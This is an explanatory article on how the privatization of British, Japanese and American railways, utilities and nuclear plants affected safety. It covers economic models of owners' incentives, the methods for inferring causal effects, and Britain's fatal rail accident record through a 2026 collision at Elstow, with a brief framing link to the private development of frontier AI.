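# Safety after the privatization of railways, utilities and nuclear power plants, and what it implies for frontier AI

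## What changes when a railway, utility or nuclear plant is privatized?

Privatization transfers an enterprise from state to private ownership. For much of the twentieth century, governments in Europe, Japan and elsewhere ran railways, waterworks and power stations, and from the 1980s many of them sold these businesses. Britain sold its gas, water, electricity and railway companies in little more than a decade. In the United States, where private companies already owned most such businesses, reform mainly loosened public control of their prices.

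Reformers privatized railways, utilities and nuclear plants to make services cheaper and better run, and seldom to make them safer. Privatization still raised safety concerns, because accidents in these industries can kill people and an owner can save money by putting off maintenance. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, now raises similar concerns. Private companies build these systems, and some people would rather have a government project do it. The older industries have decades of safety records from before and after a change of owner, but applying those records to AI requires knowing what else changed along with the owner.

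### Four changes under one name

A sale transfers ownership, along with the profits and the right to decide whatever law and contract leave open. Other things often change in the same few years. Economic regulation, the public control of prices, profits and entry into an industry, may loosen or take a new form. Companies may merge, or one integrated operator may be split into several firms linked by contracts, which is called fragmentation. Safety regulation, the public rules, inspection and enforcement against accidents, usually continues in some form, though a new body may take it over or the regulator may gain new powers. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a 2001 report written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covered American aviation, American railways and British nuclear power. The government had not deregulated safety in any of the three.

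| Case | Owner | Prices | Industry structure | Safety enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Rail, from April 1994 | State to private, in stages | New economic regulator | One operator becomes about 100 organizations; track separated from trains | Same inspectorate, new approval system |
| Japanese National Railways, 1987 | State corporation to companies meant for sale | Ministry still approves fares | Several successor companies; no general separation of track from trains | Transport ministry oversees the new companies |
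| English and Welsh water, 1989 | State to private | New regulator caps prices | Ten regional authorities become ten companies | New public bodies for rivers and drinking water |
| British Energy, 1996 | State to private | Wholesale market already open since 1990 in England and Wales | Two state companies combine; oldest reactors stay with the state | Same nuclear inspectorate |
| US reactors, from the late 1990s | Mostly one investor-owned company to another | Regulated rates to market prices | Fewer owners with more reactors each | Same federal regulator |

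British Rail is the hardest of these to interpret because so much changed at once. The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), by the transport-risk researcher Andrew Evans, lists the dangers that such reforms might bring. The firm that owns the track and the firms that run the trains might leave some duties uncovered between them. Safety information might get lost between companies, newcomers might lack experience, and working practices might change. Private operators might also spend less on safety to raise their profits. Only that last danger concerns ownership itself. A government could create the same gap in duties by splitting up a railway that it still owned.

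Enforcement changed in Britain too, although the Railway Inspectorate, which dates from 1840, survived. It had about 35 staff through the 1980s and 71 in March 1994, just before privatization. The OECD report attributes the increase partly to the coming reform and partly to earlier accidents. Each operator now had to write a safety case, a document setting out its hazards and how it controls them. The inspectorate approved the safety case of Railtrack, the new owner of the track, and Railtrack approved those of the train companies, which were its customers. Railtrack kept this role after the government sold it to private investors in May 1996, and held it until 2000.

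Before water was privatized, the regional authorities both discharged sewage into rivers and policed pollution in them. The sale came with separate public enforcers, so any later change in the rivers could be partly due to either the new owners or the new enforcers. The sale of British Energy was closer to a change of ownership alone. But British Energy combined Nuclear Electric and Scottish Nuclear, which each had their own ways of working, and the government kept the old Magnox reactors, so the plants it sold were the newer ones.

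The sales of American reactors can teach us a good deal about price regulation and consolidation, but very little about state ownership. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) reports that about half of all commercial US reactors passed from "public utilities" to independent power producers after the restructuring of electricity markets. In American usage, a public utility is a company that serves the public at regulated prices, and shareholders usually own it. Most of these sales, known as divestitures, therefore moved a reactor from one kind of investor-owned company to another. There were exceptions, such as the two reactors that the New York Power Authority, a state body, sold in 2000. The main change was in how the reactor earned money. The utility had recovered its approved costs through regulated rates, while the buyer ran a merchant plant, which earns market prices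 and has no regulated rate to cover its costs. Many buyers also assembled fleets from several sellers.

Evidence from American railroads needs the same caution. *Deregulation and Safety* (Savage 2003) recounts that they were nearly always private. Congress expanded safety regulation in 1970 by giving the Federal Railroad Administration broad powers, then reduced economic regulation in 1976 and 1980 by loosening its control of railroad prices.

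### Why a private owner might cut too far

In a hypothetical case, a worn pump costs $1 million to replace. Running it for another year adds a 10 percent chance that it fails, and a failure would do $20 million of harm to people outside the company. Waiting saves $1 million but causes $2 million of harm on average, so the public would want the pump replaced. An owner who keeps the savings and pays for none of the harm will leave the old pump in place.

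*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents a general model of this kind of choice. A government contracts with the manager of a facility for a basic service at a fixed price. The manager can then put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* and lowers quality by *b(e)*, and effort *i* into improving quality, which is worth *β(i)* after its cost. Neither kind of effort breaches the contract, because the quality at stake is non-contractible, meaning that no contract can specify it, and no court can verify it, well enough to enforce. The paper applies the model mainly to prisons. One company running a detention centre in New Jersey had a contract that named the types of worker it should hire, but it was still able to hire guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods without breaching the contract.

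Ownership matters in the model because the owner decides everything the contract leaves open. Suppose each extra unit of effort costs 1. Society would want cost-cutting to continue until the saving from one more unit, minus the value of the lost quality, equals 1, or *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. A private owner needs nobody's permission and ignores the lost quality, so it continues until the saving alone equals 1, or *c′(e) = 1*, which means it cuts more than society would want.

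A public manager needs the government's approval to cut costs, and the government does care about quality. The two bargain over only the fraction *λ* of any gain that the government could not obtain by hiring somebody else, and they split that fraction equally. The manager therefore stops at *(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1* and cuts costs too little. The public manager's incentive to improve quality is weak for the same reason. A private owner must sell an improvement to the government and receives half its value, while a public manager receives *λ*/2 of it, which is at most half.

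In this model, private provision is always cheaper, and its quality can be higher or lower. The model counts against privatization only if cost-cutting does a lot of damage and either innovation in quality matters little or public managers are about as good at it as private ones. Hart and colleagues think rubbish collection doesn't meet these conditions, because a badly maintained lorry does little harm. They think weapons production doesn't either, because the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract and innovation matters enormously. Maintenance of track or reactors looks more like their example of prisons, at least where an inspector cannot easily check the work.

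The argument also depends on how the owner is paid. Under a fixed price, the owner keeps the $1 million saved on the pump. Under cost-plus pricing, customers pay the company's approved costs plus a return, so the company would have to pass much of the saving on to them. The model does not cover cost-plus pricing, but it can be extended to regulated companies, because a regulator's policy can be treated as another incomplete contract.

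Hart and colleagues object to conflating competition with private ownership, since a private firm can be a monopoly and public bodies can compete. If customers could judge quality and choose among many suppliers, a private owner would lose income whenever quality fell, and the excessive cost-cutting would disappear. But rail passengers cannot inspect the rails, and Savage notes that customers find safety much harder to observe than price, so a firm can trade for a while on a reputation for care that it no longer deserves. New firms may do the same harm unintentionally, because they pay for equipment and training immediately but learn what crashes cost only over many years.

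Two of the model's assumptions fit dangerous industries badly. The first is that the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. This excludes the invented pump example and most of the cases people fear, though according to the paper the model could easily cover them. The second is that the government can see what the manager is doing, even if it could not prove it in court. In practice, the government may not detect a crack inside a rail or a skipped inspection.

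Researchers also disagree about why public managers have weak incentives. Hart and colleagues attribute this to how easily the managers can be replaced. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a later reply, attributes it to soft budgets, meaning that governments tend to cover overspending by bodies they control. If the reply is right, a state railway with a strict cash limit might neglect its track much as a private one would.

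### Why a private owner might maintain better

Now suppose that a failure of the same pump stops the plant. Repair and restart take 40 days, and the plant earns $400,000 a day above its running costs (these numbers are invented too). A failure then costs the owner $16 million in lost profit, and a 10 percent chance of failure costs $1.6 million on average. That is more than the price of a new pump, so the owner buys one even without considering the neighbours.

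People made both predictions when American utilities began selling reactors. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2011), an earlier version of the same study, reports that some policymakers feared profit-seeking companies would ignore safety, while others expected the companies to work hard to avoid costly shutdowns. In an article for general readers, Hausman (2014) explains that shutdowns were so costly because nuclear plants were far cheaper to run than the fossil-fuel plants they competed with, so each day of operation brought in a large profit at market prices. A utility on cost-plus rates had only a weak financial reason to decide either way, because it could pass the cost of the pump on to its customers, and probably some of the cost of an outage too.

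Moving from cost-plus rates to market prices therefore strengthens both arguments. The owner of the hypothetical plant now keeps the $1 million if it skips the replacement, and loses the $16 million if the pump fails. Which argument is stronger depends on the plant and the part.

The lost-revenue argument holds only if a fault is expensive for the owner, and much of that expense may come from the regulator. If the hypothetical plant could restart after 10 days, the expected loss would fall to $400,000 and the owner would keep the old pump. When an emergency pump that normally stands idle breaks, the plant keeps running, so the owner loses money only if an inspector finds the fault and can order the plant to close. Hausman therefore makes the argument depend on a strong safety regulator that can shut plants down. The OECD report, by contrast, cites the saying that "good safety is good business"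 and holds that private transport operators want to avoid accidents whatever regulators do. That seems fair for collisions, which disrupt service and make the news by themselves, but much less convincing for defects that nobody outside the company can see.

An owner also has less reason to prevent outages when future profits are small. If falling electricity prices cut the plant's daily profit to $100,000, a 40-day outage would cost $4 million, and a 10 percent chance of one would no longer justify buying the new pump. Hausman makes a similar exception for plants about to close, whose owners might skip some repairs because they have little future profit to protect. Savage observes that firms near bankruptcy can likewise save on maintenance and training now, then escape the claims through bankruptcy if a major crash follows.

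The argument is weakest for disasters, because an owner cannot lose more than it has and the law may limit its liability further. Suppose the worn pump also adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, but if the owner can lose at most $2 billion, its own expected loss is $20,000. The fear of losing revenue gives the owner a reason to prevent the disaster only to the extent that the same repairs also prevent ordinary breakdowns. Hausman relies on strict regulation to address the remaining risk.

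Finally, the firm that saves money on maintenance must also be the one that loses revenue when service stops. A single company that runs both track and trains meets this condition automatically. When the railway is split up, a maintenance contractor on a fixed fee may save money by doing less work on the track and lose nothing when the trains stop, unless its contract makes it pay for the disruption. Critics of British rail privatization emphasized this division of interests after a broken rail derailed an express train at Hatfield in October 2000.

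## How can a change in safety be traced to a change of owner?

Critics of British rail privatization can point to the Hatfield crash, and defenders can point to fatal crashes under British Rail, but individual crashes are weak evidence of how privatization affected safety. The OECD report accepts that some crashes after privatization might not have happened under British Rail. But others might have happened instead, and nobody can document a crash that a new owner prevented. Judging the effect of a change of owner therefore requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the change. Researchers mostly base it on the industry's past or on similar operators that kept their owners.

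### Extending the old trend

Railway accident rates in Britain and Japan had been falling for years before privatization, so a further fall afterwards is no credit to the new owners. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, fitted a curve to the accidents that happened under British Rail, extended it past 1994 and compared it with the accidents that followed. The OECD report applies the same method to Japan, and assumes that the average number of accidents in year *t* is

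*λₜ = α kₜ exp(βt)*

Here *kₜ* is the distance that trains ran in that year, *α* sets the level, and *β* is the yearly rate of change. For fatal train collisions and derailments under British Rail, *β* was about −5 percent a year, which would cut the accident rate by almost two-thirds in twenty years. A researcher can also fit the model to the whole period, letting the level or the slope change at the date of the sale, and test whether that change improves the fit by more than chance would.

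The method assumes that the old trend would have continued under the old owner. In *Economic deregulation and transport safety*, a synthesis of earlier studies, Elvik (2006) calls this "perhaps the most reasonable answer that can be given", provided the trend describes the past well. But the assumption can be wrong in either direction. If a state railway was running out of cheap improvements, for example, the extended trend is too strict a standard for its successor.

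The state railway might also have been about to adopt better equipment, in which case extrapolating its past accident rate would set too lenient a standard for the private companies. Until the end of the 1990s, Britain had about four fatal accidents a decade in which a train passed a red signal. After the railway installed a new train protection system, it had none in the years that the OECD report covers. The report attributes the improvement to the equipment and not to privatization, but extrapolation alone would credit the private companies with it.

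Some countries also reformed their railways gradually, which makes it hard to say when the old trend should end. An owner preparing for a sale might cut maintenance or clear a backlog of repairs, and either would distort the last years of the trend.

### Comparing operators that did and did not change hands

Suppose that one group of reactors averages four emergency shutdowns a year before a sale and two afterwards. Over the same years, reactors that keep their owners go from three to two. (These numbers are invented.) A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the sale with preventing two shutdowns a year. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the unsold group:

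*(2 − 4) − (2 − 3) = −1*

The estimated effect of the sale is one fewer shutdown per reactor per year. Comparing the sold reactors with unsold ones removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as better equipment or a stricter national regulator. Hausman used this kind of comparison for American reactors.

The design relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that safety in the two groups would have changed by the same amount if no sale had happened. The groups need not start out equally safe. Researchers can check whether safety followed the same trend in both groups before the sales, but this cannot guarantee that it would have continued to do so.

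The assumption can fail because of how reactors are selected for sale. If utilities tend to sell reactors after a run of bad years, those reactors will probably improve under any owner, because unusually bad luck seldom lasts. If buyers choose the reactors with the best managers, improvements that were already under way may be attributed to the sale. The sales can also change the comparison group. Owners of unsold reactors might copy the buyers' methods or improve their plants in the hope of selling them, and the design would then understate the effect.

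Even a perfect comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed with the sale, including the move to market prices and to a larger fleet. Separating these effects requires reactors where only one or two of the changes happened.

Governments usually sold a national railway or utility as a whole, so researchers can compare it only with those in other countries. *Privatization and Multi-Fatality Disasters* (Beck and Watterson, 2022) compared the UK with Germany, France and Italy, using an international database of disasters that killed ten or more people. Beck and Watterson argue that privatization led to more disasters and more deaths in the UK between 1979 and 1997, when Conservative governments sold much of the public sector.

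Their disaster counts provide little support for this. The UK had 10 such disasters in 1970–78 and 27 in the longer period of 1979–97, so the yearly rate rose from 1.11 to 1.42. Chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.624). The paper compares the countries' levels, not their changes, but its figures allow a rough difference-in-differences calculation. The UK rate rose by 0.31 disasters a year, while the average rise in the other three countries was 0.41. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of ownership, because leaving out Italy reverses the result. The average rise in France and Germany was only 0.17.

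Beck and Watterson have stronger figures for deaths. Excluding air accidents, deaths in these disasters rose from 31.4 to 40.1 a year in the UK, and by their statistical test the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the test treats every death as a separate event, when one disaster can kill over a hundred people. Their list includes the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion, which killed 167 people, and the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed 193. They acknowledge that the companies involved were private rather than privatized. Their period is also defined by which party was in government rather than by who owned each industry, so it includes the Clapham Junction train collision of 1988, which killed 35 people while the state still owned British Rail.

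### How much a few accidents can show

Analysts usually count accidents instead of deaths, because accidents are closer to being independent. British fatal train accidents between 1967 and 2003 killed an average of four people each, but three of them killed more than 30 each, so a single crash can dominate a decade's death toll. The disadvantage is that there are very few accidents to count.

If British Rail's trend had continued, the expected number of fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns on the main lines in the ten years from 1994 would have been 10.8, according to Evans's model. The actual number would vary around that by chance. If the accidents were independent and happened at that average rate (a Poisson model), the probability of 16 or more would be 8.2 percent, and the probability of 17 or more would be 4.9 percent. At the conventional 5 percent threshold, a researcher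 would therefore need at least 17 accidents to reject the claim that safety got no worse.

If the reform raised the risk by 30 percent, the average would be 14.04 accidents, and the probability of seeing 17 or more would be 25 percent. Three times out of four, the study would find no significant deterioration, even though the reform was causing about three extra fatal accidents a decade. If the risk doubled, the average would be 21.6, and the study would detect the change about 87 percent of the time. The test can therefore rule out a disastrous decline in safety fairly well, but it would usually miss a moderate one.

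These figures overstate the test's power because they treat the expected 10.8 accidents as a known number. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) gives it a standard error of 4.0. The old trend has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points a year, and the midpoints of the old and new periods are about 18 years apart. Over 18 years, an error of that size in the trend changes the expected number by about 30 percent. Random variation has a variance of 10.8 and the uncertain forecast adds another 16, so the combined standard deviation is about 5.2. That raises the threshold from 17 accidents to roughly 20. The chance of detecting a doubling then falls to about two in three, and the chance of detecting a 30 percent rise falls below one in five.

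Nuclear meltdowns are rarer still. Suppose the reactors sold in the United States run for a total of about 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a meltdown. If each reactor had a 0.3 percent risk of a meltdown per year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. We could therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the risk is below about 0.3 percent per reactor per year.

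The NRC's benchmark for core damage, meaning severe overheating of the fuel, is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, or 0.01 percent. The upper limit from the meltdown-free record is thirty times that. Reactors with ten times the benchmark risk would still have a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. Lowering the upper limit to the benchmark would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or three centuries for a fleet of 100 reactors. The absence of meltdowns since the sales is therefore almost no evidence of whether the new owners made a meltdown more or less likely.

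### Why researchers count near misses, and how the counts mislead

Because serious accidents are rare, studies usually count precursors, which are harmless or minor events that could have led to a serious accident, such as broken rails, signals passed at danger and emergency reactor shutdowns. With 10.8 expected accidents, chance variation is about 3.3, which is about as large as a 30 percent rise. If a study expects 1,000 precursors, chance variation is only about 32, so a 30 percent rise, or 300 extra events, would be obvious. In Britain, including less serious events provides far more data. British main lines had 71 fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns between 1967 and 1993, while the official record of "significant" train accidents on all British railways, most of them non-fatal, had 5,279 entries from 1971 to early 1994.

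Precursors are useful only if they rise and fall with the risk of a serious accident. A company might reduce minor derailments in freight yards but neglect the high-speed track where a derailment would kill people. Its total number of derailments would then fall while the risk of a fatal one rose.

The count also has to mean the same thing before and after the sale. Elvik, quoted in the OECD report, warns that reports of minor accidents and incidents are often incomplete and biased. Many reports may reflect concern for safety, which should go with fewer accidents. If a new owner tells staff to report every defect, the company may look more dangerous because it has started to take defects seriously. It could look safer if a contractor loses money for each reported fault and its staff stop reporting them.

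*Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, by Moses and Savage, describes American magazine cover stories from 1987 about crashes and rising numbers of near-collisions in the air. Many people took the rising count at face value and blamed the economic deregulation of airlines in 1978. Yet the studies that Elvik later combined, which used official accident statistics, gave no sign that deregulation had affected the safety of air travel.

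Definitions can change even when reporting does not. From 1991 to 2001, British railway inspectors recorded about 260 deaths a year among trespassers and suicides, and classified 49 percent as trespassers. In the following decade, an industry body counted about the same number of deaths but classified only about 18 percent as trespassers, because it counted suspected suicides as suicides without waiting for a coroner's verdict, according to Evans. Anyone comparing the two series would think that accidental trespasser deaths had fallen by more than 60 percent under private ownership.

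For these reasons the OECD report uses only accident data. This is sensible for comparing railways over decades, but it brings back the problem of having few events to count. The best precursors are probably events that an operator can't easily hide and that a regulator has defined in the same way for many years. Emergency reactor shutdowns come close, because they are hard to hide when the plant stops sending electricity to the grid.

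### What reviewers found, and what "no evidence of harm" means

In *Profits before people*, Egan, Petticrew and colleagues (2007) looked for every experimental or quasi-experimental study since 1945, in any language, of how privatization affected health and injuries in OECD countries. By the OECD report's count, they started with 13,532 potentially relevant studies (13,359 according to Evans's later review) and ended with 11 usable ones. Ten were about the United Kingdom and one was about Portugal. Only one was about railways, three were about buses, and the rest covered industries such as water, mining, cement, gas and electricity.

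A review by Egan and colleagues found no robust evidence that privatization increased injuries among employees or customers. Its most robust study did find more stress-related illness among employees after a privatization in which the company cut jobs. A later systematic review of 26 studies of outsourced public services, *Is contracting out good or bad for employees*, also found mostly negative effects on staff. Neither finding shows that customers became less safe, and public owners can also cut jobs.

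Beck and Watterson object that only three of the eight British studies they identify in Egan's review use any statistical test. This fair criticism weakens the evidence that privatization is safe, but it isn't evidence of harm. Egan and colleagues wrote that much of the debate took place "in an empirical void". Better reviews have been slow to appear. In *Going upstream*, Naik, Baker and colleagues (2019) assessed 62 systematic reviews of how economic policy affects health. They rated all seven reviews on the balance between the public and private sectors as low or critically low in quality.

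Elvik's synthesis covered 25 studies, but 18 came from the United States and so mostly concern deregulation rather than privatization. According to Evans, ten studies concerned aviation, eleven road transport, two traffic moving between modes of transport, and only two railways. Elvik found no statistically significant change in road safety. He found that railway deregulation was associated with better safety, but did not claim that it was the cause. Most of the studies assumed that old trends would have continued without the reform. If that assumption is wrong, combining the studies reduces the role of chance but does not correct the error they share.

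A study of accident rates within one industry can also miss harm that moves to another. Evans cites an American study of freight from 1973 to 1984, which found that deregulation shifted a little traffic from rail to road. Total casualties rose slightly because roads are more dangerous, though the shift need not make either railways or lorries less safe per kilometre.

"No evidence of harm" can therefore mean that precise studies rule out all but a small effect, that imprecise studies rule out only a large one, or that there are no studies at all. The evidence on British fatal train accidents is imprecise. The private railway had nine fatal accidents over the ten years for which Evans expected 10.8, and a count of nine is statistically compatible with a true average anywhere from 4.1 to 17.1. Even if the forecast were exact, the risk could have been about 60 percent lower or nearly 60 percent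 higher than expected. This count is good evidence against a large deterioration in how often fatal accidents happened, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The opposite mistake is to treat missing studies as a sign of danger. *Privatisation of government services in Australia* (Anaf, Freeman and Baum, 2024) reviewed 36 documents and found none that explicitly examined how privatization relates to health. It still concluded that privatization had probably harmed health, mainly because it seemed to worsen access to employment services and other things that affect health. That hypothesis is reasonable, but it still needs to be tested by measuring health before and after a sale.

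The University of Oxford's *New study links hospital privatisation to worse patient care* (2024) describes a review of 13 studies that followed hospitals over time in high-income countries. Hospitals typically provided worse care after they converted from public to private ownership. The result doesn't transfer directly to railways and reactors, which differ from hospitals in many ways. But a hospital treats thousands of patients a year, and bad outcomes are common enough that a modest decline in care can show up in its statistics within a few years, while a similar decline in track maintenance might go unnoticed for decades.

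A finding of no harm also applies only to the reform a government carried out, including its safety enforcement. Britain enlarged its Railway Inspectorate before the sale, and the OECD report notes that other countries maintained or strengthened safety enforcement when they deregulated transport. If accidents did not increase, accident totals cannot show whether private owners were as careful as the state or whether the extra inspectors made up for less careful owners.

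## Did railways have more accidents after privatization?

Railways probably did not have more accidents after privatization, at least in the countries where researchers have measured this. British and Japanese railways had fewer accidents after privatization than they would have had if earlier trends had continued, and American railroads became safer after Congress loosened its control of their prices. The evidence is much stronger for everyday accidents, such as a train striking a track worker, than for crashes that kill dozens of people.

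### British accidents from 1967 to 2003

Evans's 2007 study covers almost all fatal railway accidents in Britain from 1967 to 2003, along with the most important non-fatal ones. He divided them into four classes. Fatal personal accidents involve a moving train but no crash, such as a passenger falling from a carriage. He left out trespassers. Fatal train accidents are collisions, derailments and overruns (when a train runs into the buffers at the end of a line). He counted fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles separately, since most happen at level crossings. "Significant" train accidents are an official category of collisions and derailments, most of which kill nobody.

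British Rail had been reducing all four kinds of accident. The OECD report sets out how many accidents Evans expected after 1994 if those trends had continued, and how many happened:

| Class of accident | British Rail's yearly trend | Expected after 1994 | Actual | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal personal accidents | −3.6% | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | −5.0% | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
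| Fatal collisions of trains with road vehicles | −1.5% | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) |
| Significant train accidents | −4.3% | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) |

The trends are changes in accidents per train-kilometre. The forecasts for personal and significant accidents cover the nine years from April 1994, and the other two cover the ten years from 1994 to 2003. A difference of more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

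By that standard, the privatized railway did well on both personal accidents and significant train accidents. It had about a third fewer fatal personal accidents than predicted, and its accident rate was below British Rail's trend in all nine years. Allowing two standard errors either way, there were between 58 and 162 fewer of these accidents than predicted. Significant train accidents were 20 percent below the forecast. That count includes metros such as the London Underground, which stayed in public hands, so the change on the main lines may have been somewhat larger or smaller.

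These results make a general decline in safety very unlikely. However, Evans does not credit privatization with the improvement, because other causes could explain it. For example, some passengers died falling from older carriages, whose doors they could open while the train was moving. These deaths became rarer as the railway fitted central locks and bought new trains.

The forecast for collisions with road vehicles was also fairly easy to beat, because British Rail's record was improving by only 1.5 percent a year. Improvement was slow partly because fatal collisions of this kind rose from 19 in 1977–81 to 31 in 1982–86. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) suggests that British Rail's replacement of staffed level crossings with automatic ones may have contributed to the rise. If so, the private companies look better partly because of a safety problem that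 arose under state ownership.

The comparison of nine fatal train accidents with 10.8 is imprecise, and what it compares is somewhat unclear. Evans starts the privatized period in 1994, when the government broke up British Rail, but the state owned the track until it sold Railtrack in May 1996. His later figures imply that five of the nine accidents happened in 1994–96 and only four in the seven years from 1997 to 2003. The record for most of 1994–96 therefore shows what happened when a state-owned railway was divided, and is little evidence about private owners. With numbers this small, the difference between the two periods could easily be due to chance.

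The forecast also depends on which years are used for the old trend. British Rail cut its rate of fatal train accidents from 11.1 per billion train-kilometres in 1967–71 to 4.7 in 1977–81, but the rate was again 4.7 in 1987–91. Extrapolating from 1977–91 alone might have given a forecast of about 24 accidents for 1994–2003. That would probably have been too high, since British Rail had only one fatal train accident in 1992 and 1993. But it suggests that Evans's forecast of 10.8 was a fairly demanding standard, and the privatized railway still had fewer accidents than that.

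### Why more people died in train accidents than expected

One of Evans's indicators did get worse. Train collisions, derailments and overruns killed 59 people in 1994–2003, compared with the 39.6 deaths predicted from British Rail's record. The main reason is the crash at Ladbroke Grove in west London, which killed 31 people on 5 October 1999 when a commuter train passed a red signal and collided with an express.

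Evans calculated the expected deaths by multiplying the 10.8 expected accidents by British Rail's average of about 3.7 deaths per accident. Apart from Ladbroke Grove, the privatized railway had eight fatal train accidents, which killed 28 people, an average of 3.5 per accident, so the typical fatal accident was no deadlier than before.

If we exclude the private railway's worst crash, we should also exclude British Rail's worst two, the 1967 Hither Green derailment (49 deaths) and the Clapham Junction collision (35 deaths). Without these three crashes, we would expect about 27 deaths in 1994–2003 from British Rail's record, almost the same as the 28 that occurred. So the apparent increase in deaths depends entirely on how we treat three crashes in 37 years.

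The excess of 19.4 deaths has a standard error of 28.9, so it is well within the range of chance. But the test could detect only a very large change, because the difference would have reached twice its standard error only if about 97 people had died, nearly two and a half times the forecast. The result therefore doesn't show that crashes were as survivable as before, or that Ladbroke Grove had nothing to do with privatization. We need to look at the crash itself to judge whether privatization contributed to it.

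### Would British Rail have avoided the crashes?

In *Broken Rails* (2001), the journalist Christian Wolmar reconstructed the events and decisions that led to the Ladbroke Grove crash and the 2000 Hatfield derailment, and argued that neither would have happened under British Rail. According to the OECD report, Evans finds this plausible but impossible to prove. His main reply is that British Rail might have had other accidents instead, which nobody can observe.

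Wolmar's case is stronger for Hatfield, where the dispute is about how the track owner and its contractors maintained the rails. The evidence for Ladbroke Grove is mixed. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the six years before the crash, and criticized Railtrack for failing to deal with the problem. It also criticized the training of the driver, who had qualified less than two weeks before the crash and worked for a separate company, Thames Trains. A single organization in charge of both signals and drivers might have connected the warnings sooner.

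But British Rail had created much of the danger. It planned the track and signal layout outside Paddington station, and the first of the eight earlier incidents happened in 1993, while it was still in charge. Evans also notes that British Rail would have been running the same types of train.

Automatic train protection, which makes a train brake if the driver ignores a signal or speed limit, could have prevented the collision. In the 1990s British Rail concluded that the costs of installing it far outweighed the benefits, and this contributed to the government's decision not to install it across the network. An undivided state railway would therefore probably have had the same signal and no automatic protection for the train that passed it, though it might have dealt with the signal or trained the driver better.

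Evans's figures do not rule out Wolmar's claim that privatization caused both crashes. Without those crashes, the privatized railway would have had seven fatal train accidents in ten years. Even if the true average had remained at 10.8 per decade, chance would produce seven or fewer about one time in six. Privatization may have caused both crashes while the railway as a whole kept improving, or while other changes prevented a similar number of accidents.

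The weakness of Evans's reply is that a defender of privatization could say British Rail might have done even worse however many crashes had happened. The reply therefore needs evidence from accident counts. This evidence is good for personal accidents, where the railway had 110 fewer than predicted, but much weaker for fatal train accidents, where the difference was only 1.8. We also can't tell from the counts whether the new owners, the regulator or better equipment kept accidents below the predicted number.

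Wolmar's histories can also identify particular failures that Evans's method cannot, such as a warning that nobody acted on because two companies each left it to the other. A government can correct such a failure without knowing whether its reform caused more accidents overall. But it can't add up these failures to find the total effect of privatization, because the histories leave out whatever went better than before.

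### The effect of train protection

The OECD report credits the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), a simpler and cheaper form of automatic protection, with preventing further red-signal crashes after Ladbroke Grove. Britain had no other fatal crash of that kind until 2026. TPWS transmitters on the track make a train brake if it passes a red signal, and others further back make it brake if it approaches the signal too fast.

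Britain installed the system because ministers required it, not because the railway had changed owners. In August 1999, two months before Ladbroke Grove, they made regulations that required train protection on the main lines by the start of 2004. The companies had to comply whether or not the equipment made financial sense, and a state railway could have faced the same requirement. In his review of railway safety economics, Evans finds that institutional, legal and political pressure often leads railways to adopt safety measures whose benefits are well below their costs, and that automatic protection is the best-documented example.

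TPWS can explain little of the result for 1994–2003, because the railway was still installing it in 2003. It also does not account for most of the later improvement. Evans separates the accidents that full automatic protection could have prevented from those it could not, such as many derailments caused by broken track. Britain had 46 fatal accidents of the second type in the thirty years to 1996, but only three in the 23 years from 1997 to 2019. Better track, rolling stock and working methods may all have made these accidents rarer, but Evans's data cannot separate their effects.

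### British safety since 2003

Britain had no fatal train collisions, derailments or overruns from 2008 to 2019. Evans estimates that the rate of these accidents fell by 7.4 percent a year between 1967 and 2019, compared with his earlier estimate of 5.0 percent for the British Rail years alone. A rough extension of British Rail's trend predicts about 11 such accidents from 2004 to 2019, but there was only one, at Grayrigg in 2007. Even if British Rail had been improving by 6.6 percent a year, one standard error faster than Evans estimated, the prediction would still be about seven.

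This result is much better than the first decade's, but it is weaker evidence about private ownership. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the track from Railtrack in 2002, and the government classified it as a public body in 2014. For most of this period, mainly private companies ran trains on track that no private investor owned. The record shows that a railway divided in this way can be very safe, but not how safe it would have been if Railtrack had kept the track.

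Fatal train accidents have since returned. The *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* from RSSB, the industry's safety body, lists a derailment at Carmont in Scotland in 2020 and a collision at Talerddig in Wales in 2024. The Welsh crash happened in slippery conditions on a line with a modern European train control system, so better signalling does not eliminate the risk.

On 19 June 2026, a train from Corby passed a red signal and ran into the back of a stationary train at Elstow, near Bedford. The collision killed its driver and injured more than 160 passengers (Railnews, *Bedford crash train had passed red signal*, 2026). White writes in *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* that the train passed the signal at 58 mph, then accelerated, and braked only ten seconds before the impact. Investigators are still examining why it passed the signal.

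White reports that the stationary train had stopped unexpectedly after an emergency brake application. Both trains had been travelling in the same direction on the same track. Evans lists eight fatal accidents in which a train passed a red signal in that situation, but none after 1986, so this kind of fatal crash had disappeared well before privatization.

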